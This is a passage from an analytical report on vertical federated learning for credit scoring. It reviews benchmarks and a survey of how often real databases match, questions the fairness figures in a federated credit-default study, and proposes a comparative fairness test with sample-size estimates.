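The usual equal divisions of a table give companies strongly correlated features, whereas companies' features are weakly correlated in the few real vertical datasets that Wu, Hou and He examined. The correlation depends on how the features are divided. For example, suppose a table has two sets of features, near-identical within each set and unrelated between sets. The correlation between two companies' features is lowest if each company gets one whole set, and highest if each gets half of both.

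In VertiBench's tests, how features were divided among the parties made little difference to a standard neural-network method, which recognised letters with 95.5% to 96.3% accuracy. The average accuracy of a method that compresses its messages varied from 4% to 44%, and guessing would score about 4%. The tests did not measure fairness between groups. VertiBench also divides features by how useful they are for predicting the label. A fairness test would need to vary how information about the sensitive attribute s is divided as well, which the same procedure could do if it measured how well each feature predicts s.

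### How often do real databases match?

Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, studied how well the usual assumptions fit existing data. They used WikiDBs, a collection of 100,000 databases extracted from Wikidata, the public knowledge base connected to Wikipedia. They treated each database as a party, then drew 1,000 at random and compared every pair, repeating this ten times. Two databases counted as potential partners if a chain of shared columns connected them, even through other databases. They then checked which of 23 representative VFL algorithms could handle each kind of pair.

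| Relation between the two databases | Share of potential pairs | Algorithms that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared columns, and all records match exactly | 0.2% | 23 |
| Shared columns, and some records match exactly | 3.5% | 6 |
| Shared columns, but no record matches exactly | 70.9% | 2 |
| No shared columns | 25.4% | 0 |

In about two thirds of the pairs, one database had fewer than half as many columns as the other. Only nine of the 23 algorithms supported such imbalance or were tested on it.

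Wu, Qin and colleagues conclude that VFL algorithms are "not yet ready for widespread deployment". Besides the matching problem, they point to the variety of real data and to unsolved privacy risks, any one of which can stop a company from adopting a system.

The conclusion may be right, but the 0.2% figure is not an estimate of how often a bank and a shop could match their customers. The databases cover subjects from clinical research to sport, so two drawn at random are unlikely to describe the same things. A bank and a phone company would choose to work together because they share customers, and could match them by phone number. Wu, Qin and colleagues themselves associate inexact matching with records of things such as houses, routes and products.

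Their finding about imbalance has a similar weakness, because the number of columns in an encyclopaedic database is weak evidence about a shop's records. They also cite VertiBench as evidence that real vertical data are unbalanced, but its introduction describes the existing real datasets as mostly balanced.

It matters more to the bank that the experiments on all three fairness methods start with complete, correctly matched records, because two organisations rarely have exactly the same customers.

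### Systems in use

Wu, Qin and colleagues report that very few VFL systems are in use. Webank's risk models are one example from credit. For advertising, they cite FedAds, a benchmark based on real data in which only some records match. Their health examples are mostly of obstacles, such as patients not having records at every hospital, and Singapore's privacy law stopping clinics from sharing identifiable data for research without consent.

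No published figures appear to show how any vertical system in use treats different groups. The survey provides none, because its only fairness category covers whether each company gets a fair reward for its contribution.

The group gaps reported in a recent credit study deserve little weight. Chen, Estrada and Guan (2026) give a demographic parity gap of 0.021 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.028 in the abstract of *Bank Credit Default Risk Assessment Model Based on Federated Learning*, but their results section names no sensitive attribute and contains no breakdown by group. They concede that their fairness assessments are "not yet systematized". The study is also a simulation that divides data from one lender, Home Credit, among imaginary institutions.

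A parity gap of 0.021 could be large, because only 8.2% of the customers defaulted and a bank might refuse few people. If it refused 4% of one group and 6.1% of another, a gap of 0.021, it would refuse the second group about one and a half times as often as the first.

Some of the tests also fit a horizontal system better than a vertical one. Chen and colleagues simulate 50 participants, but only 20% take part in each round. This is normal for phones that all record the same features, but in a vertical system it would leave most of the features out of every round. The reported gain in accuracy, an AUC of 0.804 compared with 0.741 for a local model, might interest a bank, but it doesn't show how much the bank would gain by working with real partners.

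### A test that would allow a comparison

A useful test would run all three methods under the same conditions, together with uncorrected training and the standard fairness methods on pooled data. It would need the following:

1. Data from organisations that already hold different records about the same people. An independent evaluator would be allowed to join the records to check the results, and would also count the people whom the matching lost.
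2. Several placements of s: with the active party, with a passive party, with an outsider, and with volunteers only. Where a method was not designed for a placement, the test would measure how much accuracy, time or privacy an adapted version loses.
3. Several settings for each method, so that the evaluator can compare fairness at the same accuracy. The results should include a model that gives everyone the same prediction, as a baseline.
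4. Approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates for every group, as well as flips in each direction. All methods should face edits from the same independent generator, with separate results for permitted features and proxies.
5. One set of attackers with the same prior knowledge for every method. They should see everything that the server, the label owner and each passive party receive during training, and their success should be reported as an improvement over guessing.

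The test set would have to be much larger than those used so far. If the error rate is about 30%, measuring a gap to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 4,200 people in each group with the relevant outcome. For false positive rates, that outcome is default. At Home Credit's default rate of 8.2%, two groups of equal size would require about 102,000 test customers.

Finding suitable data is the hardest part, because privacy rules keep most real vertical datasets from being published. A smaller comparison is already possible, since the code for all three methods is public and VertiBench can divide the newer census data in many ways. It would still use artificial companies, but it would be the first to test the three methods on the same people with the same measures.
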